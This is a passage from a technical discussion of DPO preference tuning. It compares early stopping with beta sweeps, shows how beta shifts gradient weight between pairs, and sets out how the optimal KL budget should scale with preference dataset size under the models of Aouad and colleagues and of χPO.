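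Early stopping takes less compute to tune than beta, because one run with frequent checkpoints passes through many KL divergences, whereas a beta sweep needs a separate run for each value. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the quantities logged during DPO training don't show when win rate peaks. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between win rate and either pair-ranking accuracy or the loss for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but it came entirely from larger models being better at both, and it vanished within each model size. Finding the peak therefore requires an outside judge, and choosing a checkpoint by that judge's score also selects for whatever the judge overrates.

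It is less clear for DPO than for reinforcement learning that raising beta and stopping early lead to the same policy, because beta changes which pairs dominate the gradient. Suppose the policy ranks one pair wrongly, with Δ = −10, and another correctly, with Δ = 20. The wrongly ranked pair has about six times the gradient weight of the other at β = 0.1, but only 1.2 times at β = 0.01. Later updates in a high-beta run therefore come mostly from wrongly ranked pairs, while a low-beta run that stops early has weighted all pairs almost equally. The two resulting policies could have the same KL divergence from the reference policy but behave differently.

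This could make the high-beta policy better if the pairs it still gets wrong reflect real preferences, or worse if those pairs are mislabelled. Testing this would take little extra work, since one could compare the win rates of checkpoints from a low-beta run with those of the final models from high-beta runs at the same KL divergence.

Extra epochs also affect DPO differently from ordinary RLHF. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained a reward model for four epochs instead of one, the resulting gold score did not change, while using four times as much data improved it substantially. Those extra epochs trained only the reward model, whereas in DPO every pass over the data moves the policy further.

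### How the best KL budget depends on the amount of data

If errors in the preference signal are what limits the useful distance, a larger dataset should allow a larger one. Aouad and colleagues asked how much larger. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. A policy with a KL budget of $K$ nats, trained on $M$ comparisons, can then gain at most

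$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues construct a case that comes within a constant factor of this limit, whether or not the labels are noisy. While $K$ is the smaller of the two quantities, more KL divergence brings more reward. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, more KL divergence cannot raise the limit and only adds to the risk of overoptimisation. They therefore advise increasing the KL budget in proportion to $\log(pM)$.

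This growth is slow, and $\log M$ only about doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6 nats, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For normally distributed rewards, the best policy under a KL coefficient λ has a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)$. Setting this equal to $\log(pM)$ gives $\lambda = \sigma/\sqrt{2\log(pM)}$, which falls from 0.28 to 0.20 over the same range when σ = 1 and $p$ = 1. On this account, 500 times as much data would justify lowering beta by less than a third.

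χPO's error bound gives very different advice. Its two beta-dependent terms balance when beta is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 500 times as many pairs would call for a beta about 22 times lower. The penalties differ, but so do the assumptions about generalisation. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a comparison is informative only about the two responses in it, so most of the space of possible responses stays unknown however much data there is. Huang and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to a known family of functions, so each comparison helps to identify it everywhere. Language models generalise from one response to others, but imperfectly, and the right rate for DPO is probably somewhere between the two.

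Aouad and colleagues tested only part of their advice experimentally. They labelled up to 300,000 pairs with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them, and recorded the highest gold score that each could produce. This peak grew closely in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 for noiseless labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 for noisy ones. $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse, but for the smallest reward model $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

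They measured the height of the peak but not whether its KL divergence grew as $\log M$. Best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses reaches only about 8 nats, which is below $\log M$ for all but the smaller datasets. They also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of collecting more labels on the same prompts.

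Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy in these experiments. They either selected among the reference policy's own responses or reweighted them by the learned reward, which rules out the drift towards unseen responses that DPO allows. A sweep of beta at several dataset sizes, recording KL divergence and an independent quality score for each run, would show whether DPO's best distance from the reference policy grows as slowly with dataset size as their model predicts.
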